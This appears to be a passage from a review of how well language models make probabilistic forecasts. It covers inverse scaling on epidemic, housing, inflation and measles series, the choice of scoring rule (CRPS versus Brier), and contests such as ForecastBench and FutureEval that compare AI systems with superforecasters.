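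A more serious limitation is that every epidemic in the test reversed. Suppose a count stands at 100 and will either double seven times, to 12,800, or collapse to 50. One forecaster sets the p90 at 12,800 and another at 400. If the count collapses, their pinball losses are 1,275 and 35. If it keeps growing, the losses are 0 and 11,160. The higher p90 therefore has the lower average loss if growth continues more than one time in ten. Growth never continued in the simulated epidemics, so a low p90 was always better.

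Merrill and colleagues did not test series in which fast growth continued without a break, because they reasoned that these would probably show no relationship with capability and so add little. But more capable models might do much better on such series, and their overall rank would then depend on how often growth breaks. The strategy game is less open to this objection because it includes the games in which growth continued.

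### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

Merrill and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at two sizes, which separates the effects of size and post-training in a way the correlations above cannot. All four models forecast the same 100 new epidemics and 100 straight-line series, this time without a drop.

Base models don't reliably follow a request for quantiles, so the researchers gave each model the bare numbers and let it continue the list. They did this ten times for every series and calculated the CRPS from the ten continuations. These are the errors 210 days ahead:

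| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The trimmed mean leaves out the ten largest and ten smallest errors. Without trimming, the mean error for the largest instruct model is about 4 × 10⁵⁴. Even the trimmed mean is absurdly large, since no simulated population had more than a million people. The model evidently continued the exponential growth long after everyone could have been infected.

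Increasing model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and post-training had a much larger effect on the larger model. On straight-line trends, the larger models forecast as well as the smaller ones or slightly better. Post-training raised the error on these trends by a fifth at 70 billion parameters but did not raise it at 405 billion.

Post-training made the 70-billion-parameter model's error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics. The median error rose only from 190 to 230, while the trimmed mean rose about 360-fold, because the model forecast a typical epidemic about as well as before but failed catastrophically on a large minority. Both summaries are accurate, but either alone would be misleading. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the error grew at least tenfold on 63% of the epidemics and the median rose 34-fold, so the typical forecast had failed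 too.

These failures are more common in longer forecasts. At 16 days ahead, post-training made no epidemic forecast ten times worse for either model size. At 90 days ahead, it made forecasts ten times worse for 27% of the epidemics at 70 billion parameters and 51% at 405 billion.

The comparison is good evidence that size and post-training each matter in this family, but it can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Meta's process combines instruction tuning, learning from human feedback, safety filtering and work on answer format, and Meta did not release the intermediate versions. One possible cause is sharpening, in which a model becomes more certain of likely answers. If the most likely next number continues the trend, a sharpened model will seldom produce a reversal.

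The method may also exaggerate the problem. Each number a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a single overestimate can lead to larger and larger numbers, which can't happen in the same way when a model states its p90 directly. The instruct versions were trained to handle requests in chat format but received only a string of numbers. Ten continuations are also too few to describe a tail well, since there is a 35% chance that none exceeds the model's own p90. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to stated quantiles.

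### Related models, reasoning and the range of capability

The sample is small, with 28 models, and many of them are closely related. Two of the Mistral entries are the same model under different names, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano are three sizes of one release. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the strategy game analysis on subsets of the models. The table gives the correlation at the longest horizon.

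| Models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | −0.42 |
| All except OpenAI's | 18 | −0.37 |
| One per release family, chosen at random | 16 | −0.61 (median of 10,000 draws) |
| The most capable from each developer | 7 | −0.54 |
| Models that reasoned before answering | 11 | −0.56 |
| Models able to reason, with reasoning off | 6 | −0.79 |

The correlation is negative in every row and in all 10,000 random draws. Among OpenAI's ten models alone, it was −0.80 on the quantities that can fall. Duplicates and differences between developers therefore don't explain the negative correlation. Its size remains very uncertain, and several of these subsets are too small for their correlations to be statistically significant.

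The inversion was stronger among the models that reasoned than in the full set, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain it. It was stronger still among the six models with reasoning off, so there is no evidence here that reasoning causes it either. A better test is to run the same model with and without extended reasoning, which the researchers did for three of the more capable models on historical measles data. Sixteen weeks ahead, extended reasoning changed their average errors by between +4 and −22, on scores of roughly 520 to 630. In the simulated epidemics, most models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so those results may not apply to models that can reason at length about what kind of series they are forecasting.

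The models in the study have capability scores from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6), with none between 114 and 128. The researchers also tried three small models with scores between about 112 and 116, but these often failed to produce a usable forecast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is 19 points above the study's highest score. Extending the trend that far would be risky because many earlier cases of inverse scaling reversed in larger models.

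### Newer models on new simulations

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, found the opposite relationship. The team tested 24 models with scores from 130 to 162, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They paused eight FreeCiv games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times with different random numbers, so they could compare every forecast with a distribution of outcomes. On 300 questions about quantities, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.59, and it was positive at every horizon.

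The newest models probably aren't the whole reason for the change. Both studies tested at least eight of the same models, including GPT-5 and o3. Among those eight, the correlation between capability and the new scores is about +0.52, though eight models are too few for a firm conclusion.

The questions had also changed, and 240 of the 300 new ones ask for counts that cannot fall, such as the technologies a civilisation knows or the cities it has captured since turn 60. The number of technologies had a positive correlation in the earlier study too. None of the new questions about quantities covers the treasury, which had contributed most to the inversion. Because most of its questions are about growth that cannot reverse, the follow-up doesn't overturn the earlier finding about growth that collapses.

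On these new questions, the models erred mainly by expecting too little growth. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' stated 75th percentile 56% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues also built a simple baseline that adds the typical change in the other seven games to the current value. Its average error was 0.07 on their scale, against 0.40 for the best model. That gap is very large, though the baseline had information from other games that the models lacked.

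If more capable models expect growth to go further, they will score better when it does and worse when it collapses, which could explain the results of both studies.

The new epidemic test also differs from the old one in important ways. Lee and colleagues told the models they were forecasting an SIR epidemic among 5,000 people, and gave them the infection rate, the number of daily contacts and the average length of an infection. The models forecast how many people would catch the disease between day 20 and day 40 or 60. More capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.75 between capability and performance. The correlation was +0.67 when the prompt announced a vaccination campaign.

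A model with this information can calculate when the epidemic will run out of people to infect, whereas the models in the earlier test had just a list of numbers to work from. Even so, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast that ran the SIR equations forward from the figures in the prompt. The follow-up did not repeat the unlabelled epidemics, so it is not known whether the inversion on those persists above a score of 155.

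The follow-up also includes yes-or-no questions about rare events. For these, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity, with random disasters switched on. They paused 15 cities at two points each and replayed each one 1,000 times. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a true probability above zero but no higher than 5%.

On these rare events, more capable models got better log scores, with a correlation of +0.75. But every model's forecasts were too high on average. The mean true probability was 1.5%, while the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models generally closer to the truth. Answering 5% to all 940 questions would have beaten every model.

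Some of that excess arises because the researchers selected events that the replays had shown to be rare, which the models couldn't know. If 100 cities look identical in the reports, but 10 have a 30% chance of a fire and 90 have a 1% chance, the best forecast for every city is 3.9%, which is almost four times too high for the 90 safer ones. The constant forecast of 5% has an unfair advantage because it depends on knowing that all the questions in the set concern rare events. A base rate calculated from other cities is a fairer comparison, and 16 of the 24 models beat it. The relationship with capability doesn't depend on this selection, since the correlation between capability and the log score was +0.80 across all 3,000 questions.

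The equivalent test in FreeCiv gave a weaker correlation of +0.34. Models that scored well on its rare events tended to give low probabilities to everything, which hurt them on more likely events. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had the best score of the 24 models on rare events and the third worst on events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%.

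## Epidemics, house prices and inflation: historical data and the choice of score

Historical records show how often growth really collapsed, provided they weren't selected for their collapses, whereas in a simulation the researchers set that frequency themselves. Merrill and colleagues used such records to check whether more capable models also do worse on real epidemics, house prices and inflation. As with the simulated epidemics, the models saw only a list of numbers and gave five quantiles, from p10 to p90, for later values. The researchers scored the answers with the CRPS.

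| Data | Series | Models | Correlation between capability and performance | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, by country | 60 | 28 | −0.54 | −0.76 to −0.20 |
| House prices, US metropolitan areas | 19 | 28 | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.39 |
| Hyperinflations | 12 | 26 | −0.59 | −0.80 to −0.25 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | 1,339 | 28 | +0.64 | +0.34 to +0.82 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | 1,247 | 28 | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

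A negative correlation means that more capable models forecast worse. The intervals come from the standard approximation for a rank correlation and reflect only the number of models. The COVID-19 figure varies slightly within the paper, and an appendix gives it as −0.49 for 28 models.

### Booms that had already ended

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because growth in each had already broken from its trend, and they needed such breaks to test whether the inversion would appear. They acknowledge that, because they chose the series this way, they cannot say how often models would fail like this in practice.

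Scoring forecasts only on booms that ended rewards a forecaster who never expects a boom to last. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, in which, as Lerch and colleagues showed, scoring only the extreme outcomes favors someone who always predicts an extreme.

Suppose house prices are booming in 100 cities, each with a price index of 100. Two years later the index is at 130 in 70 of the cities and at 80 in the other 30. A forecaster who knows these odds, but can't tell the cities apart, sets the p10 and p25 at 80 and the other three quantiles at 130. A pessimist puts all five quantiles at 80. These are their average pinball losses:

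| Forecaster | All 100 cities | Only the 30 busts |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Pessimist | 17.5 | 0 |

On the busts alone, the better forecaster's median is 50 points too high every time, which looks like a serious bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* warns that evaluators who select cases in this way may wrongly judge calibrated forecasts to have little value. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports the same problem in some evaluations of AI weather models, which score only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred and so do not penalize false alarms.

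The objection is weaker for epidemics than for house prices. Every epidemic wave ends, so a forecaster who predicts a turn can be wrong only about the timing, whereas house prices can rise for decades. If more capable models are simply more likely to predict continued growth, they would do worse on the 19 selected housing series and might do better on a set that included booms that continued.

There are also fewer independent cases than series in the table. House prices in American cities rose and fell largely together in the 2000s, so the 19 series are close to a single event, and the 60 COVID-19 series come from one pandemic. Merrill and colleagues calculate intervals by resampling the models while keeping the series fixed. The intervals therefore reflect how much the result might vary with a different set of models, but not with a different 12 hyperinflations. They treat the housing and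 inflation results as showing only the direction of the effect.

### Thirty-five seasons of measles

The measles data avoid most of this selection. Merrill and colleagues took weekly case counts from American states and territories for the 35 July-to-June seasons from 1928 to 1962, the last before the vaccine. They included every season in which a place had at least 30 weeks of reports, a peak above 50 cases, and enough data for 12 weeks of history and at least 18 weeks of outcomes. Both mild and severe seasons qualified, and an average of 38 places per season met the criteria.

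More capable models did clearly better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but tended to do worse at sixteen weeks (−0.40) and twenty weeks (−0.41). We would expect this change of sign if the errors come from extending growth too far. If a count doubles every two weeks, a forecaster who assumes this will continue predicts a doubling at two weeks and a thousandfold rise at twenty.

The long-range result is fragile, however. When Merrill and colleagues left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation at sixteen weeks stayed negative in all seven cases but was statistically significant in only three. Without the three Mistral models it fell to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Those three models had some of the lowest average errors, at roughly 390 to 420 cases. Merrill and colleagues describe them as in the middle of the capability range, but they are near the bottom of the paper's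 own list, at 128 or 129 on a scale from 114 to 155.

Other ways of grouping the models gave stronger results. With only the most capable model from each of the seven developers, the correlation was −0.86. With one model drawn at random from each release family, the correlation was negative in all 10,000 draws, with a median of −0.41. The correlation therefore seems fairly certain to be negative, at least for these models, but its size is very uncertain.

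The data are also slightly selected. Lee and colleagues, who reanalysed the same series for their follow-up study, point out that the researchers used the complete season to make sure each forecast started before the peak. A health official in the middle of an outbreak doesn't know whether the peak has passed, so a well-calibrated one would put some probability on an immediate decline, which never happened in this dataset. The selection therefore makes sensible forecasts look too low, the opposite of its effect on the housing data.

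Merrill and colleagues found no inversion in their influenza tests, although influenza also climbs quickly and falls back every winter. A rise followed by a fall is evidently not enough to produce the inversion. The paper's abstract lists the four subjects on which the inversion appeared but leaves out influenza, which makes the pattern seem more general than it is.

### What naming the subject changed

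Forecasters usually know what their numbers measure. Someone who knows the numbers are measles cases also knows that outbreaks run out of susceptible children, and that no state can have more cases than people. If the inversion occurred only because the models lacked this information, it should disappear once they are told what the numbers are.

Merrill and colleagues report that only the COVID-19 forecasts were fixed by naming the subject. Doing so weakened the inversion on house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics, and it didn't help on hyperinflation.

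The COVID-19 result has at least two possible explanations. The name may have led the models to apply general knowledge about epidemic waves, or it may have helped them recall the particular waves, which newspapers and databases recorded in detail before the models were trained. Recall would tend to favour more capable models, since they memorise more, and would not help with a new epidemic. A test on outbreaks later than the models' training data could distinguish between these explanations.

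On measles, naming the subject seems to have improved the correlation but worsened the calibration of the model's p75. In a pilot test on eight seasons with the subject named, the correlation was −0.25 at sixteen weeks and −0.26 at twenty, compared with −0.40 and −0.41 on all 35 seasons without the name. The different choice of seasons may explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues also compared labelled and unlabelled forecasts of the same series. At twenty weeks, the outcome was above the model's p75 in 91.8% of the labelled cases and 85.5% of the unlabelled ones, whereas outcomes should exceed a calibrated p75 no more than 25% of the time.

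Both results would follow if the word "measles" lowered the models' forecasts. There would be fewer enormous overestimates, which would help the models most prone to them, and more outcomes would fall above the upper quantiles. Lee and colleagues caution that the comparison can't establish the effect for all the seasons, because it covers a small selected subset, with 84 to 247 pairs of forecasts per model.

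Hyperinflation is the most puzzling case, because the models could recognize the crises. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to the country's economy during each of the 12 periods. The models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of the 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable model in the study, identified all 12.

Both misses concerned Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, and they weren't really errors, because the models correctly described an economic boom. The currency collapsed in late 1997, after the period in the question but within the period the models had to forecast. So in at least one of the 12 episodes, the break came from the start of a crisis, and a cautious forecast that assumed the worst was over would have been wrong.

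Merrill and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't turn it into calibrated forecasts. Some of the models' behaviour supports this. They sometimes wrote midway through a forecast that the trend might break, then discarded the idea. An explicit cue about such a break made the hyperinflation forecasts worse.

But the 46 correct answers are not enough to support this conclusion. The question was about the period before the forecast, and recognising a hyperinflation is different from knowing when it will end. If anything, a forecaster who knew only that a price series came from a hyperinflation would have reason to believe that the explosive growth was real, and might sensibly raise the p90. A test for the more useful knowledge would ask when each crisis ended, or how long such crises usually last, and compare the answers with the same model's forecasts.

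### The same forecasts under two scores

The inversion disappears when the Brier score replaces the CRPS. In the strategy game, Merrill and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, and more capable models answered these better, with a correlation of +0.45. On the questions about quantities, scored with the CRPS, the correlation was −0.42 at the longest horizon. However, the two scores were applied to different questions, and models, like people, may find some question formats easier than others.

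To rule this out, the researchers turned each five-quantile forecast into a yes-or-no forecast of whether the outcome would exceed the median across 55 games for that quantity and horizon. They interpolated linearly between a model's stated quantiles to get its implied probability of exceeding that median. On the four quantities that can fall, the same forecasts and outcomes gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

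The median is one possible threshold, so for measles they tried nine, from the 10th percentile of the outcomes to the 90th. Sixteen weeks ahead, the correlation under the Brier score was +0.28 at the 10th percentile, +0.55 at the 60th and +0.43 at the 90th, and it was positive at all nine thresholds. It was also positive at all nine at twenty weeks, ranging from +0.28 to +0.57.

This may seem impossible, because the CRPS is nothing more than the Brier score added up over thresholds. If more capable models do better at each threshold, how can they do worse on the total? The answer is that nine thresholds between the 10th and 90th percentiles cover only part of the scale. Write *B(z)* for a model's average Brier score at threshold *z*, and *q*<sub>10</sub> and *q*<sub>90</sub> for those two percentiles of the outcomes. Since case counts can't be negative, the model's average CRPS is

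$$\int_0^{q_{10}} B(z)\,dz\;+\;\int_{q_{10}}^{q_{90}} B(z)\,dz\;+\;\int_{q_{90}}^{\infty} B(z)\,dz$$

A Brier score is never above 1, so the first two parts together can't exceed *q*<sub>90</sub>. The third part has no upper limit. It covers thresholds that few or no outcomes reached, and a forecaster scores badly there by giving too much probability to values that high.

For instance, a forecast whose 90th percentile is a million cases assigns at least a 10% chance to exceeding every threshold below a million. If there turn out to be 500 cases, each threshold in between adds at least 0.1², or 0.01, to the penalty, and together they add roughly 10,000 or more.

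Errors this large did occur. At twenty weeks, five of the 28 models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases. Forecasts that were too low could not have produced such a figure, because the whole United States reported fewer than a million measles cases even in the worst years. Those models must have put some of their quantiles for weekly counts in a single state in the hundreds of thousands or higher. Even if the 90th percentile of outcomes were as high as 5,000 cases, at least 95% of these models' loss would have come from thresholds above it.

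The argument is less conclusive for the other 23 models, because their errors were smaller and rank correlations don't sum across thresholds as scores do. But the bottom of the scale is too short to account for much of the loss, and more capable models did better in the middle, so the far upper tail is the likely source of the inversion for these models too. Merrill and colleagues also traced the inversion to the p90 by scoring each quantile separately.

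Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluations of language models use the CRPS, the log score, or the Brier score at a range of thresholds in the upper tail. Their measles results suggest that the last option can fail. A range that stopped at the 90th percentile of the outcomes would have missed the problem completely, so the thresholds have to extend beyond the highest observed outcome. Most benchmarks of language model forecasting use only yes-or-no questions or single thresholds, and they point out that these would not reveal such errors.

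The comparison is mildly encouraging for rare events treated as yes-or-no outcomes. More capable models are better at forecasting whether a count will exceed the 90th percentile, which by definition happens one time in ten. But people usually use "rare" for events with a probability below 5%, and nobody has repeated the calculation at the 99th percentile. The 1,247 outcomes at twenty weeks would include only about 12 events that extreme, many of them probably in the same few bad seasons.

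### Coverage and the size of the misses

According to the paper's abstract, more capable models produce worse distributional forecasts, and the problem is one of calibration. However, calibration improved with capability when measured by p90 coverage, the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast 90th percentile. This share should be 90%.

| Measure | Strategy game, longest horizon | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
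|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below the p50, average over models | 44% | 10% |
| Outcomes below the p90, average over models | 61% | 21% |
| Correlation of capability with coverage of the p90 | +0.53 | +0.54 |
| Correlation of capability with coverage of the p10 | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| Correlation of capability with the gap from p10 to p50 | +0.70 | +0.32 |
| Correlation of capability with the gap from p50 to p90 | +0.75 | +0.47 |

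Coverage of the p90 was far below 90% in both cases, but more capable models came closer to that level. They also left wider gaps between their quantiles. Language models are usually criticized for narrow, overconfident forecasts, so the wider gaps were also a change in the right direction.

*QuantSightBench* (2026) found much the same on questions about current events. Models that could search for information gave intervals meant to contain the answer 90% of the time, but none reached that rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and the lowest results were about 62%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally covered more of the answers than their predecessors. These intervals were two-sided and could miss at either end, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the coverage of a p90.

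The measles coverage of 21% is hard to reconcile with Merrill and colleagues' explanation of the inversion. They argue that the higher p90s of more capable models help in the rare cases where the outcome reaches the upper tail, but hurt more in the common cases where it stays near the median. They warn that epidemic forecasts from language models will overshoot in routine seasons.

For measles, they reverse the common and the rare cases. Sixteen weeks ahead, 79% of outcomes were above the average model's p90, and 90% were above its median. The models' forecasts were therefore too low in a routine season, which is also how Lee and colleagues describe the failure. At twenty weeks, 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the p75, with an interval of 80.2% to 84.3% from resampling the seasons. All 28 models had a rate above the 25% expected under calibration. Some of this underestimation comes from the selection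 of starting points, since all the forecasts began before a peak, but that selection doesn't make frequent overshooting any more plausible.

Overshooting can still explain the inversion if the overshoots were rare and enormous. One can work out how large they had to be. For a p90, each case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs 0.9, and each case by which it falls short costs 0.1. With 79% of outcomes above and 21% below, the two kinds of error cost the same in total when

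$$0.21\times 0.1\times \text{average overshoot}=0.79\times 0.9\times \text{average undershoot}$$

which makes the average overshoot about 34 times the average undershoot. In the strategy game, where 61% of outcomes fell below the p90, a ratio of about 6 would be enough. A ratio of 34 would be remarkable for a sensible forecaster. It is easy to reach for a model that sometimes extends exponential growth for twenty weeks, as the five models with average errors above 100,000 must have done. The explanation therefore works reasonably well for the game. For measles it needs changing, from a habit of overshooting in ordinary seasons to occasional overshoots so large that they dominate the average.

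One forecaster can easily have better coverage than another but larger errors on average. Suppose there are 1,000 measles cases in each of ten seasons. Ella always sets her 90th-percentile forecast (p90) at 800. Finn sets his at 1,200 in eight seasons, at 800 in one and at a million in the last.

| | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the p90 | 0% | 90% |
| Median pinball loss | 180 | 20 |
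| Average pinball loss | 180 | 10,024 |

Finn's coverage is exactly right and his typical forecast is much better, yet his average loss is 56 times Ella's. He would normally get the better Brier score as well. In nine of the ten seasons, he gave at least a 10% chance of more than 900 cases, while she always gave less than 10%. A hospital that planned its beds by Ella's p90 would run short every year. If it used Finn's, it would usually have enough beds, but one year in ten the forecast would be unusable.

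Coverage alone is too weak a test because it ignores how far each forecast was from the outcome. A forecaster could get perfect coverage by stating a p90 of infinity on nine questions in ten and zero on the tenth. The CRPS accounts for distance, but a worse average CRPS could mean that a model's typical forecast is worse, that its probabilities of extreme outcomes are too high in general, or that a handful of its forecasts are absurd. For these measles forecasts, the coverage and Brier results are evidence against the first explanation, and the five enormous averages show that the third applies to at least some models. Comparing the models' median scores would show how much of the inversion remains without the absurd forecasts.

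The usual frequency checks may not detect such forecasts. Suppose a model states a p90 of ten million cases on one measles question in 100. About 12 of the 1,247 forecasts at twenty weeks would then be of this kind, and each would give at least a 10% chance to a count above 100,000. If those 12 contribute only that minimum and the other forecasts contribute almost nothing, the stated probabilities add up to about 1.2 expected events. No events occurred, but that would happen to a calibrated forecaster about 28% of the time, so comparing expected with observed events would not reveal a problem. The 12 forecasts would still raise the model's average CRPS by at least 1,000 cases, when the best models' averages at sixteen weeks were around 400. Anyone who knew that the numbers were measles cases could reject a forecast of ten million a week for one state without statistics, but the main test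 did not give the models that information.

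## Forecasting contests: overall accuracy and forecasts near zero

Forecasting contests use questions about future events, so the outcomes can't be in a model's training data, as they can with historical questions. Telling a model to ignore outcomes it has already learned doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a test that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were given this kind of instruction. Contests also compare models directly with skilled human forecasters, whom the best AI systems roughly matched on ordinary questions in 2026. There is much less evidence on probabilities below 5%, and some of it conflicts.

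### How ForecastBench and FutureEval work

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered a single round of questions in July 2024.

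AI systems have mostly answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the organisers adjust the Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructs the calculation from the benchmark's code. If *s* is a forecaster's average adjusted score and *C* is the average squared error of the market prices, then

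$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{s+C}\right)$$

and a higher index is better. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their *s* is −0.0173. With *C* at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 75.6.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a ranking of major models given the same prompt, tournaments for developers' own bots, and human forecasts for comparison. A bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research a question and submit a forecast. FutureEval uses questions that Metaculus staff write by hand, including numeric and multiple-choice ones.

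The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, according to Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the remaining questions, combined their forecasts, and compared these with the professionals' combined forecasts. The score for each question is

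$$100\,\ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}$$

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

### Progress against professional forecasters

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows the bots almost level with the professionals. The table gives their average score for each season when both competed.

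| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is approximate and is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. Neither gap in 2026 is statistically significant, but the summer interval is wide enough that either side could be ahead by several points.

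In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. The bots nearly matched them on average because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

Better models account for only part of this progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate software for research and combining forecasts beat simpler bots by 5 to 11 points per question. The review equates that advantage to about nine months of improvement in the underlying models. In spring 2026, for the first time in the series, none of the bots that Metaculus runs on a single prompt reached the top ten. The best finished 18th.

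Those single-prompt bots allow a fairer comparison of models, and newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort came first in spring with an average peer score of 11.3, while GPT-5.2 at the same setting scored 8.6 and the older o3 scored 8.5. Peer scores measure how far a forecaster beats its average competitor. The intervals for these three scores overlap.

Metaculus ran eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, with the same prompt at a standard and a higher level of reasoning. All eight scored better at the higher level. If reasoning level made no difference, that would happen once in 256 times, though Wilson cautions that the comparisons aren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. The results are also average scores, which could improve without any change in the lowest probabilities.

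In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters and found no significant differences. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On questions from data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

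This was earlier than most forecasters had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human standard by 2028, and the median AI expert by 2030.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in doing so, rejects the claim of parity. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also barely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better than individuals.

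The Forecasting Research Institute concedes much of this. It warns that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the intervals for many systems overlap so much that they are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The published index is also hard to compare across dates. Dominus calculates that a rise in *C* lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same.

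FutureEval largely addresses the complaint about old forecasts because its professionals answer new questions at the same time as the bots. The professionals also have longer to think and can discuss each question with one another, but the bots still came within about a point of them in both 2026 tournaments. The questions resolve within months, so neither contest is a strong test of forecasts years ahead.

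Another objection, raised by some superforecasters in the February survey, is that questions about weather, sport and financial data favour AI because of its access to data rather than its judgement. Half of ForecastBench's questions come directly from data series. Good Judgment says some of the market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. For rare events, this matters mostly because a long data series provides a base rate, which forecasters don't have for an unprecedented event.

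The hardest objection to dismiss is that models may be copying. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
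|---|---|
| Organisers' own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score about 50. The organisers' basic models did barely better than that when they weren't given the market price. Giving them the price improved their scores greatly, but copying it exactly would have scored better still. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have.

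Dominus also compared 527 entries with a stricter benchmark, the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the price in the prompt. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than that benchmark, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them in their written explanations, so the AI systems had no unfair advantage. But a good score on these questions mostly shows that a forecaster kept the information in the price, and perhaps improved on it a little.

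A *Financial Times* test, summarised by Good Judgment, had similar results. It compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, though according to its written reasoning for one decision, it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters held their forecast at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%.

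Good Judgment counts the 100% forecast as a success. But the Federal Reserve usually makes only eight rate decisions a year, so even a perfect record since 2024 could not show that such certainty was justified. The forecast gave the rarer outcome no chance, so one surprise would have received an infinite penalty under the log score. The example still shows why forecasters who follow a market may stay further from 0 and 100% than the best people do.

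### What the overall scores hide near zero

In the spring tournament, 67% of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions resolved "no", so the events were far from rare as a group. A bot could therefore do well overall even if its forecasts for unlikely events were several times too high or too low.

FutureEval's score is logarithmic, so it does penalise very low forecasts of events that happen. Suppose the bots give an event 1% and the professionals give it 5%. The bots score −161 if it happens and +4 if it doesn't. One such event among 99 questions would lower their average by 1.6 points, more than the whole gap in spring 2026, and making up for it would take about 39 similar questions where the event doesn't happen. A season's result can therefore depend on whether one or two unlikely events happen, which is mostly luck.

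ForecastBench has the opposite problem, because errors near zero barely affect the Brier score. According to Dominus, half of its market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. Suppose a forecaster gave the less likely outcome 5% on all of these, when its true chance was 1%. Each forecast would be five times too high, but the average Brier score over all market questions would rise by only 0.0008. At the superforecasters' level, that would lower the index score by 0.16 points, compared with the one-point gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

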